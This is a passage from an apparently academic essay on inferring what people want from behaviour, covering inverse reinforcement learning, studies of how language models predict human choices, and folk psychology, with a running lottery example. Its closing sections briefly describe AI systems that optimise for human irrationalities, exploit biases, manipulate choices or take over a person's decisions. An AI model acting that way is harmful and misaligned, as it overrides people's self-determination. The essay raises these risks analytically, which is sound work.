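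The results are less encouraging for real people. These demonstrators were mostly competent, so assuming they planned almost perfectly was nearly correct. The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was perfect, a program with an exact model of planning collected 98 per cent of the reward, while the method that learned from known wants collected about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network outweighed the gain from learning biases, at least with the networks they had.

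The method that uses known wants has a further difficulty outside the laboratory. Shah and colleagues knew what their demonstrators wanted because they had created them. They justify assuming that we know what human beings want by saying that we have strong prior beliefs about what people are trying to achieve. Tom might assume, for instance, that Ana wants to catch her train and spell her address correctly, and learn from her failures how she makes mistakes. He would be applying the principle of humanity to her wants in order to learn about her planner. This helps with the lottery only if Ana errs about tickets in the way she errs about trains, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

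### Agents that use themselves as the model

A program can also follow Grandy's advice literally and use its own decision-making as the planner. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built game-playing agents that do this and cited Gordon's work on simulation as an inspiration. Each agent chooses its moves with a neural network that takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal, and an estimate of the other player's goal. To form that estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position. It then adjusts the estimated goal to make the other player's actual move as likely as possible. Tom did the same when he tried out desires for Ana until one of them led him to buy a ticket.

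In one game, two agents collect coins of three colours on a grid. Each is assigned a colour that the other cannot see. They score best by collecting both assigned colours and leaving the third alone, so each gains by working out the other's colour. Agents that used themselves as the model for their partner learned to collect more coins of the partner's colour than of the useless one. Agents of two rival designs learned to predict their partner's moves about half the time, but collected as many useless coins as coins of the partner's colour. As with the mazes, being able to predict some of the other player's moves did not mean knowing its goal.

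The method also helped in a second, competitive game, where the players needed some of the same scarce ingredients for different recipes. The self-modelling agents won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against each rival design. Their advantage was smaller in a third game, where one player had to hold a door open while the other went through. In that game, an agent could use itself as the model only after it had learned to play both roles. Across the three games, agents correctly identified the other player's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

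These are nearly ideal conditions for the principle of humanity. Two self-modelling agents playing together had the same kind of network and the same training, and every goal came from a short list. Raileanu and colleagues left the case where the other player is not "just like the self" for future work. An assistant that used its own planner to interpret Ana would face that case. If it calculated odds correctly, it would predict that it would buy tickets only if it liked them, and so would infer that Ana likes them. A machine that reasons well and uses itself as the model can therefore reach the same result as strict charity.

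### How much harm a wrong planner does

No program will have an exactly correct model of how a person chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete model would resolve many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward function.

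In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate applied a strict test, requiring the inferred reward function to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true one. A program that assumes perfect choice passes only if that assumption is exactly right. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality can also pass if its only mistake is the value of β. Because β multiplies every reward, a careless person with strong wants behaves like a careful person with mild ones. Getting β wrong therefore scales the inferred rewards up or down without changing how the policies rank.

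A weaker test requires only that the program identify the best policy. A general lemma in the same paper implies that the Boltzmann-rational assumption is then safe for anyone who, in every situation, takes each option sometimes and the best one most often. Many inconsistent people would meet this condition. Ana does not meet it under reading B, because she wants money but usually buys the ticket.

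Knowing the type of bias helps a good deal even if its strength is uncertain. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality made the inferred rewards much less accurate. Programs that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong settings did much better. A person with a known bias can even reveal more about her rewards than a perfectly rational person would. In one of their examples, a person stands near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which one she values more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers.

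Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result concerns choices on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a dial. However close the assumed planner is to the true one, the inferred reward function can be badly wrong. Suppose a program sees someone turn a dial to 0.7 and infers that she likes high settings. Its assumed planner leaves out the fact that people who like very low settings are unusually likely to choose a setting in a tiny interval around 0.7. The interval is so narrow that the true and assumed planners are almost identical overall, but the program has observed a choice on which they differ.

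Hong and colleagues think that such a coincidence is unlikely in practice. They therefore add a condition, which they explain with ice cream: once someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate still more rewarding never turns the preference round. More exactly, the logarithm of the probability of each action must be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, θ. The expected error in the inferred parameters then satisfies

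E‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average difference between the true and assumed planners, measured by KL divergence. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The constant c is larger when the probabilities curve more sharply as θ changes. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, so a designer cannot assume that it holds.

They tested the reassuring result in simulated mazes and in a game where players land a spacecraft. Ten people played the game and tended to misjudge gravity, crashing before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually mixed in a model trained to copy the human players. As the combined model came closer to human behaviour, the program estimated more accurately where the players were trying to land, and small errors in the model did not produce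 large errors in the estimate.

This gives designers a good reason to improve their models of people when the goal is clear, as it is when a pilot is trying to reach a landing pad. It helps less with Ana, because the proof assumes that only one reward function fits the data best. Hong and colleagues also had to know where the pilots wanted to land to tell whether a model of them was improving. Similarly, anyone checking a model of how Ana chooses would need to know whether she wants money or the thrill.

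## How language models read people

A program that infers what people want by Bayes' rule uses a planner that someone wrote or trained for the purpose. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, and no part of it is labelled "planner". When people ask it what a customer will buy or why a friend keeps playing the lottery, its answers depend on some assumption about how people choose, and researchers have to work out that assumption from the answers.

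### Predicting a choice and interpreting one

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested five models in 2024. They asked the models which gamble a person would choose in 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles. Suppose someone can have $3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4. The gamble pays $3.20 on average, so someone who maximises the average payoff will take it, but many people prefer the certain $3.

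In the second experiment, the models instead had to infer what people wanted from what they chose. It used the task that Jern, Lucas and Kemp had given to people, who judged from someone's choices how much she liked one item. Someone who takes a single black sweet instead of a bag of four others probably likes black sweets, but we learn little when someone takes a mixed bag because it is the only one on offer. Each model compared 47 such choices two at a time, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking.

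The table gives correlations for models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Model | Predictions and what people chose | Predictions and the highest average payoff | Inferences and people's inferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
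| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

People's own choices correlated at only 0.48 with the highest average payoff. GPT-4o therefore expected people to calculate far better than they do, but it ranked the sweets almost exactly as human observers did.

This is possible because the two tasks are judged by different standards. A prediction is right if it matches what the chooser does, whereas an inference counted as right in this experiment if it matched what other observers inferred. Human observers also tend to presume that people choose sensibly, and two interpreters who share a false assumption will agree even though both mispredict the person who takes the certain $3. A model and a neighbour might both infer that Ana enjoys the draw when in fact she misjudges her chances.

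Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict choices between the same gambles, so they could not show that people's predictions are as far off as the models' were. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people expected others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves. The models erred in the same direction, but the size of the error may differ.

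The wording of the questions may also have exaggerated the gap. The questions described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which a reader could take to mean that the person picks whatever pays most. Stating the goal is still a fair way to find out what planner the model assumes, because in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms it supplies the reward function and leaves the model to supply the planner.

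A follow-up test suggests that the wording was not the whole explanation, since GPT-4o evidently adjusted its predictions to who was choosing. When the chooser was a monkey, the correlation between its predictions and the highest payoff fell to 0.87, compared with about 0.97 for men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions were also closer to people's actual choices, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with at most 0.55 for the predictions about men and women.

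The researchers also fitted 18 psychological theories to the predictions that GPT-4 Turbo made without writing out any reasoning. One was prospect theory, the source of Kahneman and Tversky's decision weights, and it needed almost no distortion of the chances to fit the predictions. A model that predicts people's choices without this bias is unlikely to adopt reading B, on which Ana wants money and overrates her chances, and will tend to treat her purchases as a matter of taste.

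### How newer models choose for themselves

If a model predicts people's decisions by consulting its own, its predictions will inherit the peculiarities of its own decisions. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, chose much like someone maximising average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, that correlation was below 0.5. None of the leading models had a correlation above 0.42 with the human participants. The researchers compared different versions of the same open models and traced the difference between the two groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

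These figures come from three basic pairs of gambles that bring out the ways people depart from maximising, so models may differ less from people in ordinary choices. But the models' preference for the highest payoff does not seem to depend on the prompt mentioning it, since *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models with reasoning switched on maximise expected gains even without being told what to aim for.

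Language models become more rational in only some respects as they improve. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like responses on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational responses on tasks about beliefs.

Games raise a further difficulty, because a player has to predict other players. In a "beauty contest", each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If the others pick at random between 0 and 100, the best guess is about 33. A player who expects everyone to reason that far will pick 22, and each further step of reasoning lowers the number. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that a model takes a fixed number of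 these steps, which depends on its size. Changing the settings partly reproduced the spread of human answers, but not the strategic reasoning that produces it in people.

The studies of gambles and biases asked models what they themselves would choose, not what a person would choose. They therefore don't show whether the gap Liu and colleagues found has grown or shrunk in 2026 models. A model that calculates better might predict that everyone calculates, or it might also be better at predicting people's mistakes.

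### A model trained on human choices

Another way to get a stand-in for a human mind is to train a model on records of what people did. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta. They added parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number and trained them on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices.

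To test Centaur, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants from its training. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made (a geometric average, calculated from the reported log-likelihood of −0.44). The figure was 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training and 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its advantage over Llama when the researchers changed the story around a task from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, or tested it on logical reasoning, which they had left out of the training.

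One test measured how well Centaur could predict other players' moves in economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time about human players and 35 per cent about artificial ones. People given the same task in an earlier study had also done better with human players. Binz and colleagues count the 35 per cent figure in Centaur's favour, because a model of human thinking should fail where people fail. The same figure would be a defect for someone who wanted accurate predictions about an unusual subject.

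Critics doubt that Centaur does the tasks at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text for four experiments on which it had done especially well. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. With either change, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four experiments. When given only people's earlier choices, it did so in two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. However, it did worse with every altered text than with the original, so the missing information had been of some use.

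The order to choose J is a weaker test than it looks, because the rest of the transcript showed a participant who was not choosing J every time, and anyone predicting that participant would be right to disregard the order. The experiment does indicate that Centaur is predicting somebody else's behaviour and not following instructions itself. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also describes Centaur's task this way, as completing a story about another agent, and allows that Centaur may do it very well.

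A model that stands in for a person has to do more than continue a record that the person began. When Binz and colleagues fed Centaur its own responses in a game with two slot machines, it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human figure of 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reported weaker results. In a task where the better option changes partway through, some runs of Centaur never adapted. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur was less accurate than people and more often persisted with a rule that no longer applied. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested Centaur models on a new game that requires players to gather evidence before making a final choice. They performed near chance and no better than comparable Llama models.

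Centaur therefore predicts people's behaviour well in experiments like those it was trained on, but is a doubtful substitute for them elsewhere. Even where it predicts well, it may not think as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating similar behaviour as a sign of similar mechanisms, and Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition".

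### Projection and perspective-taking

People overestimate how many others share their choices and knowledge, and researchers have looked for the same tendencies in language models. Between February and June 2024, Choi, Hong and Kim (*People will agree what I think*, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B four stories that Ross and colleagues had used with Stanford students in the 1970s. Each model played 40 students with different names, and was asked to choose an option and estimate how many people would agree. But a model often made the same choice for all 40, so the researchers couldn't compare estimates between students who chose different options. They therefore assigned the choices themselves and asked the model only for the estimates.

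All four models showed a false consensus effect in three of the four stories, but its size varied widely. In the story about writing a term paper alone or in a group, Claude 3 Opus's estimates differed by 20 points between the two assigned choices, while GPT-4's differed by only 0.3. The Stanford students' estimates had differed by about 21 points.

Because the researchers supplied the choice, this is not clear evidence that the models attributed their own preferences to others. A model playing a student might have given the biased estimate that such a student would give. Choi and colleagues add that the effect also appeared when models chose freely and their answers split. That is closer to real projection, although the models were still playing characters.

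Projecting knowledge is easier to test, because the right answer is known. A woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking. A model that has read the whole story must ignore the swap to say what she believes is in the cup. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to help models do this by splitting the question into two prompts, an idea they took from simulation theory. The first asked which events the character knew about. The second gave the model only those events and asked the original question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about false beliefs in ToMI, a set of short stories in which someone moves an object. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

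| Model | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Perspective first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.3 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39.3 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 |

Some scores fall below 50 partly because the Llama models often declined to answer, which counted as a mistake. Taking the character's perspective before answering improved the scores of three of the four models and slightly lowered that of Llama 2 13B. On a second set of stories, GPT-4 improved only from 89 to 92 per cent, but it had helped to write those stories. Much of the benefit disappeared when the researchers put both steps into a single prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All these scores date from 2023, so they don't show how often a 2026 model makes such mistakes.

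The first prompt does what Tom had to do when he kept his own opinion of lotteries out of his simulation of Ana. Its success does not show that the models were simulating, because an interpreter who reasons from a theory of minds also has to know which facts the subject is aware of. The method deals only with knowledge. It could remove the odds that Ana has never seen from a model's input, but it would provide no information about whether she wants the thrill or the money.

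### Three ways to produce the same answer

Suppose a model predicts that Ana will keep buying tickets when the price rises. It might have reached that answer by any of three routes:

- **Applying a theory.** It has learned general facts about people from text, for instance that gamblers overrate small chances, and applies them to her.
- **Imitating interpreters.** It gives the answer that people who discuss lottery players usually give, whether or not that answer is correct.
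- **Using its own decision process.** It takes on her beliefs and wants as pretend inputs, works out what it would choose, and attributes that choice to her, as a simulator does in Goldman's account.

The difference affects how to correct a model's mistakes. A model that applies a theory should improve when it learns a new fact about gamblers. If a model instead uses its own decision process, more training in mathematics could make it worse at predicting them.

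We cannot tell how a language model predicts people's behavior from the accuracy of its predictions alone. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a language model trained only on artificial arithmetic problems, in which probabilities and amounts occurred about as often as they do in real life. Its internal representations could account for people's choices between gambles, and between rewards now and later. Its training data contained nothing about people, so it had no theory of them and no interpreters to imitate.

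A better test looks at the steps between the situation and the choice. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, did this for models' own purchases, using 12 models that included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They started from a theory on which a shopper values a jar of jam at

α_Q × quality − α_P × price

where the two weights depend on the occasion. Browsing in a specialist shop makes people treat jam as a luxury, which raises the weight on quality relative to the weight on price. Cues of this kind made every model more likely to choose the expensive product, as they do with people. The researchers then varied prices and qualities slightly to estimate the weights in the ten models that allowed it. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed the human pattern, in which price comes to matter less and quality more.

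The models made human-like choices without the change in weights that, according to the theory, produces those choices in people. If the theory is wrong about people, the result shows less about how models differ from them. But the method could still help researchers distinguish the three routes. They could estimate the weights behind a model's own purchases and the weights behind its predictions of what Ana would buy. If the two sets matched closely, especially in weights that no human shopper has, that would suggest the model was using its own decision process to predict Ana's choices.

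Detecting imitation requires cases where human observers are reliably wrong, as they were about the couples in Kruger and Gilovich's experiment. A model that also expected the spouses to flatter themselves might be imitating observers or applying a popular theory. Imitation would be more likely if the model's errors followed those of human observers from one question to the next, including on questions that no popular theory covers. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this in a version of the sweets task with electric shocks. People's inferences departed further from the rational model, and GPT-4o's followed people's, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.74 for the closest rational model. The researchers note that models and people might also share some mental shortcuts.

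Their other results fit more than one explanation. GPT-4o's own choices followed the highest payoff about as closely as its predictions of people did (0.93 and 0.94), which would be expected if it based those predictions on what it would choose itself. An interpreter with a theory that people are rational would produce the same two figures. The lower figure for monkeys shows that GPT-4o also used some information about how choosers differ, so if it was simulating, it was not relying on simulation alone.

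Stich and Nichols's test is to check whether damage to someone's own decision-making also impairs her predictions of others. This is hard to do in people but feasible in an open model. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* locates activity inside one such model, gpt-oss-20b, that encodes its choices. *Sparks of Rationality* altered models' decisions by adding emotional signals directly to their internal states. Researchers could make the same kind of change while a model predicts what Ana will do. If the model's own choices shifted but its predictions about her did not, it would not be predicting her by its own decision process. If both shifted, researchers would still have to rule out that the change had affected everything the model wrote, perhaps by checking that its answers to arithmetic or geography questions stayed the same.

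## Whether an interpreter's own psychology may settle what someone values

Suppose researchers worked out exactly how a language model, or Ana's neighbour Tom, comes to say that Ana buys lottery tickets for the thrill. They would know which assumption favoured that reading over the one on which she wants money and overrates her chances, but not whether Tom or the model is justified in making it. Anything that picks one reading over the other is a symmetry-breaker, even a coin toss. A legitimate symmetry-breaker also gives us good reason to treat Ana according to the reading it favours.

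An interpreter can defend relying on his own psychology in three ways. First, he has to assume something, and people already share the assumption that other minds are like their own. Second, a mind like Ana's is well suited to understanding hers. Third, words such as "want" and "mistake" get their meaning from the way people interpret each other, so human interpretation sets the standard for applying them.

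### Necessity: something has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an interpreter who assumes nothing about how Ana chooses cannot learn what she wants. Engineers face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and an algorithm estimates a reward function from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that any such algorithm assumes a model of how people form preferences, whether or not its designers state one. If that model is inaccurate, the estimated reward function may be wrong too.

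Armstrong later looked for the missing assumption in human psychology. His essay *Three anchorings* calls people's models of themselves and each other the most promising source, because people very often agree about who is being irrational. *Humans interpreting humans* gives examples: someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and a drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. Nearly everyone, including the people described, accepts these claims without any brain scans. Armstrong turns this agreement into an explicit normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other's actual preferences and rationality.

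This answers the complaint that Tom is merely projecting, since anyone who makes it has to say what Tom should assume instead. But an interpreter who assumed that everybody picks the worst option could defend himself in the same way. Sharing an assumption helps people predict what help others will offer them and argue about it in common terms, but it doesn't make the assumption a good one. For example, if everyone in a town mistakes shyness for contempt, their shared assumption harms shy people.

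The human reading of what someone values is not justified just because it feels simple and natural. Armstrong argues in *Preferences as an instinctive stance* that it feels that way because we already have the mental machinery for it. People can easily think "Thor is angry" about a thunderstorm, but that is a far more complex hypothesis than electromagnetism. He adds that an AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could still conclude that people are fully rational, and that the AI would not be wrong.

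### Reliability: a similar mind as an instrument

Armstrong attributes the agreement between interpreters to the economy of natural selection. People assess each other with the same kind of mental machinery, and it tends to be the machinery they use on themselves. He also suggests that our goals evolved together with our expectations about how people with such goals behave. If so, Tom's mind should be well suited to reading Ana's.

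We trust a thermometer because it reads correctly where we already know the temperature, as in boiling water. We can come to trust Tom's predictions in the same way. For example, he expects Ana to be annoyed if someone takes her ticket, and she is. His judgments about what she wants are harder to test, because we would need cases where we know what she wants by some other means. His neighbours' agreement doesn't provide such a test. If they agree with him because their minds work the same way, they would agree whether or not they were right, just as two thermometers from one faulty batch can both read three degrees high.

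A defender can reply that in some cases we can be almost certain what someone wants. A woman with her hand on a hot stove wants to take it off, and Tom gets this right, so we may trust him in slightly less obvious cases. But in most of these easy cases people do exactly what serves their wants, so the cases do not test whether Tom can tell if an action reflects a want or a mistake.

Everyday slips are a better test. Ana puts salt in her coffee, and Tom says she meant to use sugar. She tastes it, pulls a face and pours it away. Over a lifetime Tom sees thousands of such slips, and the people who make them usually confirm his reading. That is decent evidence that he can recognise mistakes people later notice and correct, but it does not show that he can recognise a mistake someone makes every Friday for thirty years without noticing it.

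Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. A reader of *Humans interpreting humans* commented that everyone may agree that a man is angry without agreeing on whether his anger is a friend's passing temper, a resolve to kill, or a performance.

### Meaning: what counts as wanting

The missing test matters less if the way people interpret each other partly determines what wanting is. In football, the rules and the practice of referees similarly determine what a foul is, so nobody wonders whether everyone in the game has always been wrong about it.

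David Lewis's view that folk psychology gives "belief" and "desire" their meaning is of this kind. Suppose an interpreter says that Ana desires money but always picks whatever loses it. On Lewis's view, the interpreter is misusing the word "desire", as well as saying something unlikely, because the state attributed to Ana does almost nothing that a desire for money does.

Lewis also gave his interpreter more information than Armstrong and Mindermann gave theirs. In Elliott's description of the task, the interpreter may know every physical fact about an ordinary man called Karl, including how his body and brain work, how his species evolved and what he would have done if his life had gone differently. She lacks only a description of him in mental terms. The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so it does not show that her task is impossible.

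Some philosophers go further and say that science has nothing to teach our everyday practice. Gibson quotes Jennifer Hornsby, who warns against assuming that experts could correct our ordinary understanding of each other as physicists correct folk physics. If she were right that they can't, no experiment on small probabilities could bear on whether Ana is making a mistake. But people do accept such corrections. When they learn that we are often wrong about what influenced our choices, they trust our explanations of those choices less, and nobody thinks they have changed the meaning of "because".

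A community can fix what a word means without getting every case right. English speakers decide what "poisonous" means, but they can still be wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous. Similarly, if Tom says that Ana loves the draw, then learns that she never watches it and feels sick until it is over, he will take back what he said. The standard is therefore what people would conclude once they had the relevant facts, not Tom's first impression.

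Sometimes even that standard will not give an answer. Elliott notes that Lewis thought folk psychology was imprecise and settled little about unusual cases, and that this didn't bother him. Suppose everyone on the street knew how excited Ana gets, what she thinks her chances are and how she feels on Saturday morning, and still disagreed about whether she wants the excitement or is misled by it. If human practice is the standard, neither side has missed a fact, and an assistant that announced the true answer would be making it up.

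In a comment on *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a reader called Veedrac objects that it is simply a fact that people like some things more than others. We can assign numbers to temperatures in many ways, even giving colder things higher numbers, without changing which of two cups is hotter. Armstrong replies that an outside observer would not find any particular preferences in us, and that it is enough that we find them ourselves through empathy and reflection. The two views may be closer than they seem. Once "hotter" has a meaning, it is a fact that one cup is hotter, and once "want" has a meaning, many facts about wants follow. An observer without our concept of wanting would miss those facts, but need not be wrong about anything else.

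### Whether Tom must first interpret himself

Tom's own behaviour fits as many decompositions as Ana's does. If he uses himself as the model of what wanting is, he first has to know which of his own states are wants. If he relies on his sister to tell him, the same question arises about her. This regress doesn't arise when Tom only predicts behaviour, because he can run his own decision-making without labelling its parts. It begins when he calls the state he has imagined a desire for money rather than, say, a habit of hoarding.

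Tom might stop it by introspection, since he remembers hoping or being bored, and these memories are not part of the behaviour to which the theorem applies. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Tom may correctly remember feeling excited when he bought a ticket but be wrong that he bought it because of the excitement. Since he can feel excitement but not a bias, introspection probably leads him to attribute too much of his behaviour to his wants and too little to his mistakes.

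Examining the mechanism inside a person would also give an interpreter more than behaviour to go on, but the parts of a brain carry no labels, so Armstrong later proposed choosing the labels. People often compare two imagined situations that differ in one respect, as when Ana thinks that she would rather be rich than poor, or that she had better not go down a dark alley. Armstrong takes such comparisons as the raw material of her preferences. *Three anchorings* acknowledges the philosophical drawback that two agents with exactly the same behaviour could then have different preferences. This conflicts with some versions of functionalism, which define a mental state by its function.

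The choice is sensible, since most people would give comparisons like these as examples of preferences, but Armstrong himself acknowledges that it is a choice. A scanner that found the comparison in Ana's brain would reveal what she wants only to someone who already accepted his definition.

If practice fixes the meaning of "want", Tom never had to start by working out his own wants. Children learn to apply the word to themselves and to others together. A child reaches for a cup, an adult says, "You want your milk," and the child soon says the same about a baby or a dog. This stops the regress, but the authority then belongs to the people who taught Tom the word, and other people learned it from different teachers.

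### Interpreters who are not alike

In a 1983 book on folk psychology, Stephen Stich drew an unwelcome conclusion from this kind of dependence. On his account, when Tom says that Ana believes the ticket might win, Tom means that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead him to say, "The ticket might win." Two states can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they are about. How similar they must be, and in which respects, depends on who is comparing them and why.

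Stich describes Mrs T, an elderly woman who has lost most of her memory. She says that President McKinley was assassinated, but she can't say what an assassination is or whether McKinley is dead. Most people hesitate to say that she still believes it, because she has lost nearly all the beliefs that they themselves connect with it. An interpreter whose memory had failed in the same way might not hesitate, even though Mrs T's own state would be the same.

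The argument also applies to wants. Suppose one interpreter grew up in a family that chose its lottery numbers together every Friday, and another in a family that saw gambling as taking food from the children. Each will look for the state of his own that is most like Ana's, so the first will find anticipation and the second weakness.

Joan Miller's 1984 study shows that such differences exist. According to a textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Culture*, she asked people to explain some everyday actions. For each group, she took the explanations that cited either the person (a personality or an attitude) or the situation, and calculated the share that cited the person. Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, which summarises her data, reports that this share was higher among people in the United States than among Hindus in India, and that the gap was wider for adults than for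 children. This suggests that people learn much of the difference as they grow up. In a passage that Armstrong and Mindermann quote, Miller attributed the difference to "contrasting cultural conceptions of the person" rather than to what each group knew.

Work on other groups suggests the same. *Culture and Cause* reports that American and Chinese students explained social events differently but not physical ones, so the difference did not extend to causes in general. It also reports that English-language newspapers explained crimes more by the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers explained the same crimes more by his circumstances. Lillard, in *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, surveyed experiments and ethnographic reports to ask which parts of the European-American picture of the mind are universal.

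These findings support Stich's worry only indirectly. The researchers compared explanations by character with explanations by circumstance, not wants with mistakes. Someone who says "She is a thrill-seeker" explains Ana's behavior by her character, and someone who says "everyone in her office buys one on Fridays" explains it by her circumstances, but neither claims that she has misjudged the odds. Both explanations can also be true. Miller's results make it likely that cultures also differ over what counts as a mistake, but she did not measure that.

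Interpreters who disagree about thrills and odds may still agree on a good deal. Probably none of those in these studies would say that Ana has no wants, or that she always picks what defeats them. An assistant can rely on this common ground without taking sides between cultures. It might settle the rest by the standards of Ana's own community, since she has to live with the result. This is better than using the programmer's standards, but the answer is still partly relative. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a decomposition reflects its maker's culture, personality and past, and even how someone put the question to her. Ana's neighbours differ in most of these ways, and Ana herself changes in some of them from year to year.

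### Mistakes that nobody marks

If Tom gives small chances too much weight, as Ana does, he will predict her purchases correctly and see nothing wrong with them. An assistant that copied him would do the same on a larger scale. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that systems trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. Such an assistant would look for ways to get Ana more tickets instead of explaining the odds to her.

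An interpreter that assumes Ana wants whatever she does would also be unable to recognise manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an agent overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own choices serve that function badly. A mild example would be an advertisement that gets Ana to buy things she has no use for. But on the interpreter's assumption, her choices always serve her wants perfectly, so it will conclude that she is getting what she wants however an advertiser, or the assistant itself, changes her behaviour.

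The natural reply is that Tom should use his judgement of the purchase, not his own inclination to buy. People can be tempted by a bet and still judge it a bad one, especially a day later or when somebody else is making it. An AI that learned from such verdicts would learn the idea of a mistake as well as the idea of a want. This helps with every bias that people recognise but with no others, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers have discovered many biases only recently. Before anybody noticed that irrelevant numbers shift the prices people will pay, an AI that learned from people's verdicts would have treated the shifted prices as true preferences.

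For mistakes of this kind, an interpreter needs a standard that does not come from anyone's simulation. Two candidates are the probability calculus and what Ana would say about her purchases after a good explanation of the odds. Neither is neutral, since enjoying a draw is consistent with the probability calculus, and a good explanation could change her tastes as well as correct her beliefs.

Recognising mistakes can also be dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong point out that a system that has learned where people are irrational can exploit them. Even a well-meaning assistant has a reason to interfere. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is less than fully rational, an agent that cares only about satisfying her reward function does better by taking over her choices. They admit that their definitions do not yet capture ideas like self-determination. A good interpreter of Ana would therefore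 have to know what she wants from the lottery and also how much she minds other people running her life.

### An AI that uses its own mind

In essays from 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued that people can use their own brains as stand-ins for other people's because human brains share nearly all of their design. Doing the same for a mind with a different design misleads them, as when a novelist gives an alien human jealousies. Yudkowsky also argued that a machine that cared only about making paperclips could understand human pain very well without feeling any sympathy, since it could rely on an accurate theory instead of its own reactions.

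An AI therefore does not need to resemble Ana to predict her, and if it doesn't resemble her, its own reactions are weak evidence of what she wants. An assistant that calculates odds better than she does, and judges her by its own reactions, would mistake her error for a preference. This is a real danger, given how recent reasoning models choose gambles.

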